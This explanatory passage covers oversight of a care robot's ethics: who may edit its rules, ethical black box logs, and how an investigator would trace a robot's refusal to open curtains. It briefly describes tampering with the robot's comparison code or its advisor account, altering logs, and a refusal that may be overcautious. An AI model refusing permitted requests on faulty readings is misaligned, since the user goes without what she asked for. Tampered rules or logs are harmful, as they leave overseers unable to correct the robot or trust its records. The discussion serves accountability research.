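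Even these proofs could miss a change like the one in the shell game, because they take the result of each comparison as given, including which task keeps the human further from danger. If someone reversed the code for that comparison, the robot would prefer the more dangerous task, and the proofs would still succeed. They would also succeed if someone changed the distance at which the layer classifies the human as in danger. A re-check therefore needs test cases with actual distances and known correct answers, and the person who edits the rules shouldn't be able to edit those tests.

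### Who has the final say

Designs differ in who may change the robot's ethics and how much they may change.

| Design | Who decides | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol ethical layer | Engineers | The code that compares outcomes |
| Planner with several moral theories | Stakeholders | The ranking of the theories |
| Fuzzy rule for the curtains | The user | How much each garment counts towards "dressed" |
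| Medication robot with an adjustable character | The care home, within limits set by an experienced practitioner's judgements | Three numbers for autonomy, well-being and risk |
| GRACE | The Moral Advisor | Rules and their priorities, one case at a time |

The Moral Advisor has the broadest powers. According to *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, it can be the user, another human overseer, an expert committee, a set of norms a community has agreed on, or a mixture of these. The planner may be allowed to challenge a rule, but the advisor always makes the final decision. When the advisor objects to an action, it gives feedback containing the action, the type of action it expected instead, and the reason. For the curtains, this might be "you refused; you should have followed the request, because the window faces a blank wall." The Moral Module could turn this into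 a rule for similar windows. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the reason as well as the result.

This works only if the advisor notices the case. If the advisor says nothing, the module treats the action as acceptable, even when a user has had no daylight for a week and doesn't know whom to tell. The advisor and the robot may also have different information. For example, a daughter who hears the robot's refusal from the hallway may object without knowing that her mother is undressed.

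A mixed advisor can contradict itself. The user may object that the robot should have followed her wish, and her daughter may later object that it should have protected her privacy. The module can't satisfy both, because they require opposite rankings of the same two rules. If it follows the latest objection, the last person to object decides what the robot does with the curtains. An attacker with access to the advisor's account could also change the robot's ethics through a series of plausible objections, without touching its code.

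For a dressing robot, it seems best to divide authority by subject. The user could decide how much privacy she wants in her bedroom, while the care home decides when the robot calls a nurse. Engineers would maintain the software and the tests but wouldn't decide either matter. A mandatory national standard, such as the one China is planning, could set limits that none of them may cross.

### The ethical black box

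Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal state so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened. They call the box "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to use social robots without one, not because it makes ethical judgments. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the record should include the internal state of the robot's ethical governor.

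Researchers have built several such recorders. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) mentions models for two robots, the small wheeled e-puck and MIRO. Bremner and colleagues built one into their ethical layer. The recorder stores timestamped records of the robots' positions, the actions the layer considered and their scores, the layer's beliefs, the rules it applied and the task it selected.

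A log like this can show whether an error came from a bad prediction or a bad rule. In one of their tests, the robot misjudged the walking times and approached the stand-in for a human from the side, instead of meeting it on its path. Comparing the predicted and actual positions shows that the simulation was inaccurate, and the list of scores shows that the layer chose correctly from the predictions it had.

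Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a draft standard for the log's format in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). One record identifies the robot and a person responsible for it, another summarises what the box contains, and the rest store data on the robot's operation. They suggest recording movements and short-range sensors about every 2 seconds and a camera image about every 10. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect the robot's behaviour. They also propose letting the robot answer "Why did you just do that?", but this conflicts with the one-way flow because the robot would have to read its own log.

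The draft covers motors and sensors better than ethical decisions. It has an optional field for a decision and its reason, with the example of a robot turning left to avoid an obstacle. It has no dedicated fields for the rule version, rejected options or predictions, but manufacturers can add their own.

### The entries behind one refusal

Suppose the dressing robot refuses to open the curtains, and the user complains the next day. To explain the refusal, an investigator would need roughly these entries:

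| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and request | 8:05:12, "Open the curtains" |
| Facts, with their source and confidence | Undressed: 94%, bedroom camera. Highly distressed: 12%, voice and smart watch |
| Missing facts | No reading for "lights on outside"; the module assumed they were on |
| Rule set | Version 14, approved by the care home on 3 September |
| Options and predictions | Curtains: people in the street see the user. Lamp: nobody sees the user |
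| Rules applied | Privacy exception applied; distress exception did not |
| Verdict and reason | Opening forbidden because the user is undressed |
| What the robot did | Withheld the motor signal, explained why and turned on the lamp |
| What happened next | The user said, "But I'm wearing my nightgown" |

The investigator can correct one entry at a time and run version 14 again. If the robot opens the curtains when the entry is changed to "dressed", and the user was dressed, the camera reading caused the refusal. If she was undressed but the window faces a blank wall, the prediction was wrong. If the facts and predictions were right and the refusal still seems wrong, the care home should look at the rule. The nightgown may be a harder case, since the camera may have recognised it correctly while the rule defines "dressed" differently from the user.

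This method needs the rules that applied at the time, because the care home may have changed them since. If a language model gave the verdict, the log also needs the full prompt and the model version. Even with these, a second run may give a different answer.

The investigator should still talk to the people involved. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and witnesses, then compared their accounts with the black box data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. In the curtains case, the user may be the only person who can say whether the camera was right.

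### A record that people can trust

A manufacturer or care home may have a reason to alter the log after a complaint. The draft standard gives each record a non-cryptographic checksum, a short code calculated from the record's contents. The checksum can reveal accidental damage, but someone who deliberately changes an entry could calculate a new code to match.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a stronger record for groups of robots and software agents. Each component signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The recorder seals the messages in batches and links each batch to the one before, so later changes can be detected. To assign responsibility, the software replays the incident with some messages changed or removed. If either of two messages was enough to cause the harm, each gets a score of one half, whereas a test that corrected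 one message at a time might clear both. Deleting evidence makes the result less certain but doesn't clear anyone.

This would be useful if the camera software, ethics module and robot came from different suppliers. So far, the tests have used language models solving maths problems and incident models based on public records of robot accidents, so they don't show how well the method would work in a home. A valid signature proves which component reported that the user was dressed, but the report could still be wrong. The record also leaves out anything that happens outside its channels, such as a visitor opening the curtains by hand.

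Better evidence usually means less privacy for the user. The draft black box has optional fields for camera images, sound clips and the text of conversations. At one image every 10 seconds, the robot would store 60 pictures of the user undressed or partly dressed during ten minutes of dressing, even if it kept the curtains closed to protect her privacy. Even without pictures, the log would record when she gets up, when she is distressed and what she asks for at night.

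Deleting the images protects the user, but then nobody can check whether the camera was wrong. It might be reasonable to keep a few encrypted images from around the time of each refusal and delete them after a month unless someone complains. Bremner and colleagues want outsiders to be able to examine such data, because car companies had so far restricted it to their own experts. Such access makes sense for an independent investigator, but much less for someone who is merely curious about the user.

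The draft saves space by replacing the oldest records with new ones when the box is full. At one record every 2 seconds, a box with room for 400 records would cover only about 13 minutes, so the record of the refusal would be gone long before the user complained. The robot would have to store refusals separately or have much more memory.

### What standards and laws require

The main published standard is IEEE 7001-2021, which the engineering association IEEE released in March 2022. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft behind it. The draft rates transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. At one level, a care robot might explain to its user why it did something, and at a higher level it might also answer questions such as "What would you do if I fell down?" Accident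 investigators need a record of events and, ideally, of the robot's internal decisions.

The separate ratings are useful because a detailed log may be enough for an investigator but meaningless to the user. However, the ratings measure how well people can understand the robot, so a robot with a terrible curtain rule could still score highly.

The black box format has less official standing. The researchers issued it as a first draft for comment and, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, presented it to robotics experts and policy makers at a roundtable with a UK parliamentary group. No final version seems to have appeared by October 2026.

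The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events. Du and Chen describe this requirement as already in force, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).
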